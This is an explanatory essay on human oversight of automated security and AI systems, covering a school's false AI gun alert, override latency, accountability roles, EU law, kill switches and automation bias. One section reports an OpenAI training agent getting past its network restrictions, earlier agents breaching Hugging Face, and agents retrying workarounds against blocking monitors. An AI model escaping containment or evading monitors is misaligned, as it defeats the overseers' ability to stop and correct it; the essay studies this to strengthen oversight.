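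Having more recipients also makes it more likely that at least one will miss a cancellation. If each of fifteen people independently has a 98 percent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 percent. With five recipients, it would be about 10 percent. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but a single call can still bring the police.

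Making every cancellation final is risky because a cancellation can be wrong. In its reply to the lawsuit, Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That rule would have been right at Kenwood, where, according to the complaint, the principal forwarded a screenshot from the original alert, but it would be a bad rule for a teacher who sees a gun in a student's hand ten minutes after reviewers have cleared the picture. The software may also miss guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that a student injured in a 2025 shooting in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that it failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

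A workable rule would distinguish new evidence from evidence the reviewers have already judged. Anyone who sees a gun should call the police at once, whatever the system's status. Someone who has only the image already reviewed should take it back to the reviewers, who can reopen the alert if they change their minds. This requires someone to be available to answer a principal's call, including in the evening.

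The proposed remedies differ mainly in how much they rely on people remembering what to do. The district promised reminders in its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns to two named officials. The Inspector General recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The students' lawyers want cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and they want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone.

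The dispatch check looks like the best of these. The lawyers who propose it have a case to win, but it would have worked even though the principal had missed the message. Its weakness is that it depends on the caller saying that the report came from an AI alert, because a dispatcher who hears only of "a suspicious person with a weapon" has no alert to look up. The lawyers also recommend telling the responding officers that the report came from an AI alert. When the gun is real, checking would delay the response by a few seconds.

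The same thing can go wrong on a computer network. Suppose the analyst decides that the renaming on the file server is harmless and reconnects the server. The agent has meanwhile reported the renaming as ransomware to the system that manages logins. Ten minutes later, that system locks the administrator's account because the analyst's correction did not reach it.

### Operator, supervisor and accountable owner

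After the Kenwood incident, each organisation defended its own part. Omnilert said its system had operated as designed, the superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do, and the police said officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. All three statements could be true. In its update, the district specified who may validate or cancel an alert, but it did not name anyone who answers for the whole process, from the camera detection to the police response.

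Ghanem argues that much of the confusion about human oversight comes from treating it as one job, and divides it into three roles.

The operator approves or performs individual actions. At Kenwood, the officials who cancelled the alert acted as operators, and on the file server the operator is the analyst on duty. Operators need to be competent at the task and have the relevant information and enough time. Ghanem would not count someone who lacks these as providing oversight.

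The supervisor watches the system as it acts within its permitted limits, can veto an action or halt the system, and audits a sample of its decisions. In a security operations centre, the supervisor might be the shift lead. A supervisor needs a view of the whole operation more than detailed knowledge of each case.

The accountable owner decides what the system is for, sets the policy on what it may do alone, accepts the remaining risk and answers for outcomes, including those of fully automatic actions that no operator saw. Ghanem thinks people make better decisions when they expect to have to justify them. An owner who would have to explain a payroll outage to the board will probably ask about the change calendar before switching the agent on.

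Ghanem writes in one place that the supervisor "defines and tunes" the envelope, but elsewhere reserves any change to it for the owner. The safer reading is that the owner sets the limits and the supervisor may only tighten them. If the system may isolate up to five workstations per incident, the supervisor could lower that limit to two during a busy weekend but could not raise it to ten.

Ghanem also wants the owner to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models. This rules out the head of the security team that runs the agent, who would be the obvious choice in many companies. An executive responsible for the services that the agent can interrupt would be more independent, but would know less about ransomware and might be too quick to restrict the agent after an outage. A company could reasonably choose that executive and require written advice from the security team.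 In a small firm, one person may have to be both operator and supervisor. It is riskier for the owner to take on either role, because they would be judging their own work.

### A record for a wrongly isolated server

Responsibility is harder to assign when outside firms are involved. A company may buy its agent from one firm and pay another, a managed-service provider, to watch the alerts at night. Kang and colleagues propose recording each party's role, its authority (what it may do), its duty (what it must do) and the evidence of whether it fulfilled that duty. After an incident, an investigator goes through these records to find which control failed and who could have prevented or noticed the failure.

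Suppose that the agent isolates the file server at 2:14 on Sunday morning because of the administrator's script. The provider's analyst opens the alert at 2:20 and recognises the script at 2:24, but has no right to reconnect the customer's production servers. The customer's on-call manager finally answers the phone at 3:09 and reconnects the server. The record might read:

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence | What the evidence shows |
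|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Set the envelope, suspend the agent, reconnect servers | Keep the envelope current, rehearse overrides, staff the on-call phone | Envelope versions, change calendar, call log | The calendar listed the script, but nobody had connected it to the agent. The manager took 45 minutes to answer |
| Vendor | Update the agent, withdraw faulty response steps | Test the agent within the envelope, disclose known limits | Version numbers, test reports, update records | No test included bulk renaming by a maintenance script |
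| Managed-service provider | Hold actions that await approval, escalate to the customer | Open alerts within 15 minutes, preserve records | Alert times, escalation log | The analyst opened the alert in six minutes and called the customer at once |

The outage lasted 55 minutes. The agent's mistake and the analyst's review took up the first ten, and the other 45 were spent waiting for someone with the authority to reconnect the server. Retraining the detector might prevent the next mistake, but letting the provider's analyst reconnect the server when the change calendar explains the activity would shorten every outage of this type. It would also give attackers one more account they could steal and use to reconnect an infected machine.

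Kang and colleagues count the evidence as sufficient if at least 95 percent of the required items are available. With twenty items, the customer could lose one and still pass. That seems too lenient if the missing item is the version of the envelope in force at 2:14, because without it nobody could tell whether the agent was allowed to act. A few items should probably be compulsory regardless of the percentage.

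They also offer a formula for how heavily an incident should count against the customer:

*L* = α*E* + β(1 − *P*) + γ*S*

Here *E* is 1 if the action fell outside the envelope and 0 if it fell inside. *P* is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the action within the time allowed. *S* is 1 if the customer had materially failed any of seven conditions of good practice, and 0 otherwise. The conditions include a declared envelope, independent testing, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and regular override drills. The weights α, β and γ are a policy choice.

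Suppose all three weights are 1 and the customer had met the seven conditions. The planned maintenance put the action outside the envelope, so *E* is 1. The customer allows 15 minutes for an override, and the on-call manager has answered within that time on six of the last ten night calls, which suggests *P* is 0.6. *L* is then 1 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4. If letting the provider's analyst reconnect the server raised *P* to 0.95, *L* would fall to 1.05, and most of that would come from the unconnected calendar.

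Kang and colleagues do not intend *L* to measure damages, and they say that meeting the seven conditions does not automatically give legal immunity. A low value does not show that the vendor is to blame, because the formula rates only the customer. Because its weights are so arbitrary, *L* is most useful for comparing incidents within one company.

A customer has to arrange some of this before an incident. If the contract does not require the vendor and the provider to hand over their logs, the last two rows of the record may stay empty.

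### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places oversight duties on those who build and use "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate, the provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

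Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The Act does not apply to American schools, but Kenwood suggests a gap in this approach, because the rule on competence and training covers the people assigned to oversight, and the principal was on the list only for awareness.

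The Act has stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The requirement would not cover a system that detects guns without identifying anyone.

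It matters that the two reviewers check each match separately. If each wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 1 percent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and usually agrees with it, the figure could be close to 10 percent, and the second review would add very little.

Companies do not have to meet these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometrics, employment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

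The agent on the file server will probably stay outside the high-risk duties even then. The Act's list includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, but under recital 55 in its preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recital 54 treats biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and data protection similarly. Some doubt remains because recitals guide how a law is interpreted but lack the force of its articles. The exemption is also limited to tools intended solely for cybersecurity, so if a company also used the agent to rate its employees' behaviour, the agent could fall under the Act's employment category. Banks have a separate exception, because the Act leaves fraud detection out of its credit-scoring category.

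The EU's NIS2 directive applies to cyber defence more directly than the AI Act does. It covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, and requires their management bodies to approve and oversee cybersecurity measures. Member states must ensure that those bodies can be held liable for infringements. These rules give a hospital or a power company a stronger reason to name an accountable owner than anything in the AI Act.

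Ghanem reasonably reads the AI Act as preventing responsibility from passing to a machine, but the Act does not specify which employee answers when an override fails. Its duties fall on providers and deployers, which are usually companies. A company could comply with Article 26 by assigning trained overseers and still have no individual who is responsible for the result.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

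In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on a person who had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

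One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on what they could see and took much of the blame.

The principal at Kenwood was in a partly similar position. She did not design the text messages or decide how many people would receive them, and the district could not show that it had trained her. But she chose to involve the police on the basis of a picture that trained reviewers had already judged. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* lists her among the defendants. Omnilert, the county and the school board are defendants too.

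Ghanem worries about the opposite failure, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap. When a system learns its behaviour from data, its designers lose the control that would make it fair to hold them responsible, and nobody ends up responsible. The two failures can easily occur together. If nobody at a company is accountable for the system, people will tend to blame the analyst whose name is on the alert.

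A common reply to Elish's problem is that authority, information and time must match responsibility. Someone can fairly be blamed if they had all three and did not use them, but not if they lacked any of them. Ghanem's conditions for effective oversight make it fairly easy to check whether an operator had all three. An auditor can compare the median review time with the time available, look for missing fields in the decision records, and measure how long an operator takes to halt the system in an exercise.

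On the network with 1,010 alarms a day, three analysts have time to review only 144 properly. A job description that makes them responsible for every alarm creates a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. To treat them fairly, the owner would have to hire more people, reduce the number of alarms, or accept in writing the risk from unread alarms.

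Matching responsibility to control can still leave the human operator responsible. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash could steer and brake, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them from becoming complacent about the automation. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver was partly to blame, but it is hard to see why Uber's share of the blame should have counted for so little.

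### Protecting people who override in good faith

Even an analyst with the authority, information and time to override may decide it isn't worth the personal risk. An analyst who reconnects an infected server has made a visible mistake, but most people will blame the software if the analyst leaves a healthy server disconnected until Monday.

Suppose that reconnecting an infected server would cost the company €200,000, and leaving a healthy one offline for the day would cost €20,000. If *p* is the probability that the server is infected, reconnecting it has the lower expected cost when 200,000*p* is less than 20,000(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below about 9 percent. But an analyst who would be disciplined only for reconnecting an infected server does better by never reconnecting any, so the company's disciplinary policy discourages analysts from overriding the system even when an override would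 be better for the company.

Aviation offers a partial model for judging analysts' decisions. EU Regulation 376/2014, on reporting aviation incidents, defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A security team could adopt a similar rule and judge analysts by what they knew at the time, whether they overrode the system or left its action in place. If the rule protected only overrides, analysts would be under pressure to override the system when they should not.

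The analyst should have to write down a reason, even if only a sentence, because good faith is hard to establish afterwards without a recorded reason. Someone other than the analyst's manager should judge disputed cases, since the manager may have written the rota that left one person covering the night.

Protecting the employee should not leave the injured party without a remedy. If a mistaken override shuts down a customer's business, or a mistaken report brings armed police to a school, the organisation can compensate those it harmed without dismissing the person who made the decision.

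Safety investigators sometimes apply a substitution test, associated with the psychologist James Reason, in which they ask whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same position. At Kenwood, an investigator could try this by giving ten other principals the same alert on a phone and sending the cancellation while they are zooming in on the picture. If several missed the cancellation, disciplining one principal would leave the others just as likely to call the police next time.

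## Stopping and reversing an action in time

An analyst with the authority to reconnect a server and the company's full backing can still reconnect it too late. Override latency is the time between when a person should step in and when the override takes effect. The faster harm builds up, the less latency a company can accept.

The delay has six steps. When the agent wrongly isolated the file server on Sunday morning, they went like this:

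| Step | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The problem shows | 2:14 | The agent cuts off a healthy server |
| Someone notices | 2:20 | The provider's analyst opens the alert |
| Someone understands | 2:24 | The analyst recognises the administrator's script |
| Someone decides | 3:09 | The on-call manager, who has the authority, answers the phone |
| Someone acts | 3:09 | The manager sends the command to reconnect the server |
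| The action takes effect | 3:09 | The server's connections return |

The last step took seconds here, but it can take much longer. A switched-off laptop cannot receive a command, and some systems keep using an old permission for minutes after someone changes it.

Breaking down the total outage time by stage shows which improvements are worth making. A clearer alert might cut the time to understand the problem from four minutes to one, but the outage would still last 52 minutes.

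The owner then has to compare the total with how long the harm takes to occur. If nobody needs the file server before Monday, 55 minutes on a Sunday night does little harm. If harm builds up at a steady rate *r* and the company can bear a loss of *D*, the override has to take effect within *D*/*r*. For the ransomware, that limit was one minute, and the analyst took six minutes just to open the alert. A stop button is too slow for a limit that short, so the owner has to rely on rules set in advance for what the system may and may not do.

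### Two and a half hours at OpenAI

Organisations rarely publish how long each step in stopping an AI system takes, but OpenAI did so after an agent it was training got past its network restrictions on 20 September 2026. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (Infobae, 2026), a Spanish-language news article, gives clock times from the same report. The incident began at 9:50, the alert followed 12 minutes later, a reviewer saw it at 10:05, and staff stopped the run by hand at 12:34. By these times, a person had the case open for 149 of the incident's 164 minutes, or 91 percent.

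An automatic shutdown should have ended the run much earlier, but it failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports. According to Infobae, OpenAI admitted that the failure caused confusion about whether to stop the run. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) quotes the company as writing that staff stopped the run "when this was resolved". So most of the delay seems to have come between noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Staff may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, or taken the lack of a shutdown as a sign that the run could continue.

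OpenAI already had a rule for this situation. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before the incident, explains that a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Infobae describes the September alert as one of the highest level. It came at 10:02, so the teams should have paused the run by 10:32, but they missed that deadline by about two hours.

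The rule is good in principle because doubt leads to a pause. But it may be weak because it gives three teams the same duty, so each can wait for another to act. Giving one named person the duty to stop the run at 10:32 would have left less room for confusion.

Whether 164 minutes is too long depends on the threat. OpenAI replayed the records of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face through its newer monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even at September's pace of 164 minutes, staff would have stopped them with over 27 hours to spare. That pace would be too slow to stop an intruder who reaches a second machine in half an hour. The replay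 was also an easy test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the monitoring, and nobody had to make a decision under time pressure.

Response times also leave out the cases that nobody notices. Forkast reports that OpenAI's later review found similar attempts that the monitoring had not flagged.

Pistillo and his colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research worry about many alerts arriving at once. People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged transcripts a week. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them at that rate would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and his colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. Most of the 5,000 flags would also probably have the same cause, in which case a single stop would deal with nearly all of them. But staff need permission to stop an agent before reading every flag. A company could decide, for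 example, that 20 flags from one agent within ten minutes are enough to suspend it.

Several American politicians want the law to require an off switch. Infobae reports that bills from Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, would require one in every AI system sold in the city, with fines of $25,000 per case. OpenAI had an off switch in September but took two and a half hours to use it. Senator John Kennedy compares his own proposal to the cord that cuts a jet ski's engine when the rider falls off, which works without a human decision. That would be faster, but an automatic stop also responds to false alarms, and few security alerts are as unambiguous as a rider falling off.

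### The chance of an override in time

The earlier formula for how heavily an incident counts against a customer included the probability of a timely override. Kang and colleagues call it the intervention probability and define it as

*P*(*s*, *t*) = Pr(a qualified person overrides the action within τ, given *s* and *t*)

where τ is the longest override latency the company allows, *s* is the agent's control state and *t* is the time. The same team may have a high probability on Tuesday afternoon and a low one on Sunday at 3 a.m. They suggest estimating it from logs of who acknowledged which alerts, records of whether the override channel was working, and confirmations from on-call staff.

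Suppose that the company allows 15 minutes. The person on call acknowledges an alert in time in 95 percent of cases, understands it correctly in 90 percent, and finds a working channel for the command in 98 percent. If the three are independent, the intervention probability is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

so about one override in six comes too late or never comes. Each step looks fine by itself, which is why a company that reports only its acknowledgement rate will think it is safer than it is.

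Assuming independence makes little difference here. If the three failures never coincide, they add up to 17 percent and the intervention probability is 0.83. If they coincide as much as possible, it is 0.90. A bigger problem is that the figures describe quiet days. During an attack, staff face many alerts at once, and the attacker may have disrupted the network they use to respond. If the figures then fall to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the intervention probability drops to about 0.34.

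Adding a second person on call and a second channel, each as reliable as the first and independent of it, raises the probability of acknowledgement to 0.9975 and the channel's reliability to 0.9996. The total still stays just under 0.90, because people misunderstand one alert in ten. If better alerts then raised correct understanding to 0.98, the total would reach about 0.98.

Kang and colleagues propose an audit test in which at least 95 percent of overrides should take effect within the time limit τ. The 95 percent threshold is a default that each operator can change.

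A team can pass this test by accident if its log includes only completed overrides. Suppose that 100 incidents needed an override, 84 got one in time and nobody responded to the other 16. The team would score 100 percent because every override in the log was within the limit. The auditor therefore has to count a missing override as one that took longer than the limit.

Showing that a team meets the standard also takes many cases. Even if every override is in time, a company needs 59 in a row before it can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of timely overrides is at least 95 percent. At one drill a quarter, that would take almost 15 years. Real overrides should therefore count towards the record, and most drills should be short enough to run every week.

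### Four kinds of stop

An operator who decides to step in still has to choose how much to stop.

- **Cancelling one action** reverses a single decision and leaves the agent running. The manager reconnects the file server.
- **Suspending one type of action** removes a permission everywhere. The agent may still isolate laptops but no longer isolates servers.
- **Moving to a safe state** leaves the agent only the authority that can do little harm, such as ranking alerts and slowing down suspicious programs. The halt state described earlier works this way.
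- **A full halt** switches the agent off completely.

The narrowest stop that works is usually the best, because it leaves the most defence in place. But cancelling one action often doesn't work. The administrator's script is still renaming files when the manager reconnects the server, so the agent will isolate the server again four seconds later. Before reconnecting it, the manager has to pause the script or add a temporary exception for the script on that server.

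AI agents make this problem harder. Pistillo and colleagues point out that monitors built to block an agent's actions generally block them one at a time, so the agent can keep trying workarounds at machine speed. After two or three blocked attempts of the same kind, pausing the whole agent makes more sense than blocking a fourth.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system again, according to a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Stopping the run dealt with only one agent, and OpenAI widened the pause because the gap in its network controls could have let other agents through as well.

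### Two channels, and what an attacker gains from a halt

Kang and colleagues require at least two independent ways to move an agent into the safe state. If each fails 2 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every 2,500 cases.

The channels for stopping an agent often aren't independent. A button on the agent's console and a command typed on a laptop may both need the same login system. If the agent locked out many users at once, the people who could stop it might well be among them. Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected its data centres for about six hours. By the company's account, the failure also broke many of the internal tools that its engineers would normally have used to repair it.

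A more independent second channel might be an emergency account with a separate provider that can revoke the agent's credentials and that the agent cannot lock. The people on call need to know when to use it. In September, OpenAI had a working manual stop, but staff were unsure whether to use it when the automatic one failed.

Stopping a security agent is riskier than stopping most machines, because the agent may be the only thing holding an attacker back. If the company halts its agent after the mistake on the file server and takes 55 minutes to restart it, an intruder already inside the network has plenty of time to reach a second machine. An attacker can also cause the halt, either by setting off false alarms until the team loses patience and stops the agent, or by stealing an account that has permission to stop it.

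Kang and colleagues therefore want the change to a safe state to reduce what the agent can do without creating new ways to attack. They also ask for a map of the systems that depend on the agent. The plan for a halt has to cover actions already in force. Suppose the agent has isolated three infected laptops and blocked 20 addresses for 30 minutes each. If a halt releases everything, the laptops rejoin the network still infected. If the firewall relies on the agent to remove expired blocks, a halt leaves all 20 in place after their 30 minutes are up. A sensible plan would keep the laptops isolated, let the firewall remove the blocks on its own timer, and put extra analysts on duty until the agent is back.

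Anyone on a factory floor may hit the emergency stop, because a stopped machine is usually safe. Fully halting a security agent may not be, so it seems better to let any analyst on duty suspend a type of action or trigger the safe state, but to require a second person for a full halt.

### What rollback cannot undo

Stopping the agent prevents further actions. Rolling back an action returns the affected systems or people to their previous state, which can take far longer.

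Kang and colleagues ask for a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action. The written procedure should state what must be true before and after the rollback, which other systems it depends on, what permissions it needs, the order in which to restore things, and how to check the result. For actions that people cannot fully reverse, they ask for a documented fallback that keeps the remaining risk as low as possible.

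The order in which the team reverses the agent's actions matters. In the migration example, if the team reconnects the server before unfreezing the application's account, the application starts, fails to log in and may set off a new alarm. Nobody can restore the open sessions that the agent ended. Customers can log in again, but they lose whatever they had not saved.

Other effects are permanent too. Nobody can recall a message after a customer has read it, or recover the hours a hospital spent working on paper. A rollback can also destroy evidence, since restoring a server from a saved copy overwrites the traces an investigator would need.

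Recovering from a harmful action can take much longer than stopping it. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, for example, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its detection software for Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, or about 109,000 for each minute it was available. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

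Withdrawing the CrowdStrike update protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, so they could not download the correction. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the update file by hand. On 25 July, six days after the 78-minute incident, CrowdStrike said that more than 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again.

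The crashes did not result from an AI system's decision, and Kang and colleagues cite the outage only as evidence that security tools can themselves disrupt services. But an agent that made the same wrong decision on every machine at once would cause the same problem. A faster human response would have helped somewhat, but releasing the update in stages would have helped much more. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1 percent of those computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company later promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them.

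### Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading

Finance has the longest experience with automated systems that lose money faster than people can stop them. On 1 August 2012, ordinary software caused Knight Capital, an American trading firm, to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order.

Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one. The setting that switched on the new code also revived an old, unused function on the eighth server, and that server kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

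Knight lost time at almost every step. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. They then rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it worked correctly, which revived the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident.

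The account where the positions accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million under the Market Access Rule, which was already in force. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not expressly require a kill switch, although the main American exchanges offer one.

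A 2017 EU technical standard requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. Automatic checks must test each order's price, value and volume before it leaves the firm. Another required control disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on. The firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

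A kill switch cancels unfilled orders. It would have stopped Knight's losses from growing but would not have reversed the four million trades already made, so the checks before each order matter more. Those checks work during the minutes when people are still trying to understand the problem. Similarly, the limit of five isolated workstations per incident prevents a security agent from isolating a sixth, however long the analyst takes.

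### Running an override drill

An override drill tests whether people can stop and reverse the agent's actions within the time limit. Participants know the drill is coming, unlike in the covert exercises described in a later section. The analyst on duty, the manager with the authority to reconnect servers, the managed-service provider, and a user of the affected service who can say whether it works again all take part. An observer from outside the team keeps time.

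For the file server, the observer might run a harmless renaming script on a spare server and let the real agent isolate it. The observer starts timing when the agent acts, rather than when the analyst picks up the phone, and records the time of each of the six steps and how long the rollback takes until the users' programs work. The team tries both channels, even if the first one works. In some drills the renaming should imitate real ransomware, so that leaving the server isolated is the right answer. Otherwise staff would learn to reconnect every server without checking it.

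A drill fails if any of these things happen:

- The override takes effect after the limit, or only someone without the proper authority could carry it out.
- Either channel does not work.
- The rollback is incomplete or takes longer than the time allowed for it.
- The agent repeats the action after the override.
- Another system or person goes on acting on the original alarm because the correction never arrived.

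Kang and colleagues propose suspending the agent's authority to act alone after a failed or slow rollback rehearsal, until a retest. The company gave the agent that authority on the assumption that people could undo its mistakes, and a failed rehearsal is evidence that they can't. It makes sense to apply the same rule to a failed override.

Suspending the agent leaves the company exposed to real attacks, but the company can limit this exposure by suspending only the permissions affected by the failure. If the team could not restore a server in time, the agent loses its permission to isolate servers but can still isolate laptops. It may also still slow a server down while it waits for approval. A retest deadline of perhaps five working days keeps the suspension short.

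A team that meets the 95 percent standard will still fail about one drill in 20 by chance, while a team with an intervention probability of 0.84 will pass about five out of six. A single drill therefore can't separate a good team from a mediocre one. The running record is a better way to tell them apart, and a single failure is mainly useful for finding which step failed.

Suspension also gives managers a reason to make drills easy, for example by holding them on weekday mornings with the best analyst on shift, so the observer should choose the times and include nights and weekends. Kang and colleagues want companies to publish how often they rehearse overrides and rollbacks. A team should also repeat the drill whenever the agent, the login system or the on-call rota changes, since a stop that worked in the last drill may depend on an account that someone has since deleted.

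## Why human reviewers miss the system's errors

Everyone in an override drill knows that something needs their attention, but during routine work the analyst first has to notice that the system is wrong. People often fail to notice even when the evidence is on the screen. They may accept the system's answer too readily, lose focus, overlook errors because they are rare, or have too much to read.

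### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers can measure it by showing people the same wrong answer and telling only some of them that it came from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek teachers.

Each teacher saw a piece of student work, a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. The others saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the rest that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own grade.

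A teacher who left the harsh grade unchanged would be 3 points off. On average, teachers were 1.38 points off when they thought a colleague had proposed the grade and 1.58 when they thought AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). They found no clear effect for lenient grades, but the confidence interval of −0.63 to 0.41 means an effect as large as the one for harsh grades remains possible.

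Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account from one of the researchers' universities, describes teachers as less likely to correct a harsh AI grade. But the experiment's main measure was the size of the remaining error, which could have grown because fewer teachers corrected the grade or because their corrections were smaller. The proposed grade also seems to have mattered more than whether it was attributed to an AI or a colleague. Even when the proposed grade came from a colleague, the teachers' own grades were off by nearly half of the original 3 points, although the list made the right grade easy to work out.

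Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI looked competent to the teachers. This explanation is shaky because the teachers answered the questions about competence after grading, and they rated human graders as more able. The effect seemed larger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but some of these comparisons are too uncertain to guide the choice of reviewers.

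A security agent's false alarm is like a harsh grade because it treats a harmless program as malicious. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect that analysts will let wrongful isolations stand. But the teachers made one judgement about an unfamiliar grader, while analysts see the same tool make mistakes every day. If 99 in 100 of its alarms are false, analysts may well trust it too little.

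Even experts can trust an AI system too little. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, seeing AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, so a warning not to trust the AI would have made their performance worse.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

The teachers had the right answers in front of them, but people who supervise AI agents usually have to find the evidence themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a silent defect that they missed in the other two. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

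Participants failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, or 79 percent, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them did check the code. In one task, the agent's program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got in the 71 tasks:

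- In 65, they did some check beyond the compulsory one.
- In 40, they tested a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they recognised it.
- In 26, they fixed it. Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

Participants missed the defect most often because they checked the wrong thing. A log showing that an analyst opened an alert and ran two queries is therefore weak evidence of oversight. Confidence was also a poor guide, since participants were about as confident when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. Time was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, although some of the extra time probably went on repairing the defect.

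The nearest equivalent in security is an analyst who reads an agent's report that a burst of file renaming was harmless and must work out what the agent failed to check. The pattern of mistakes probably carries over to this work better than the 61 percent failure rate, because the tasks were short and low-stakes, and the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task.

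### Attention over a shift

The classic measurement of fading attention comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied radar watch-keeping in the 1940s. Volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened twelve times every half-hour. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26 percent in the second, and slightly more after that. Most of the decline came within the first hour, so cutting a shift from twelve hours to eight would hardly have helped.

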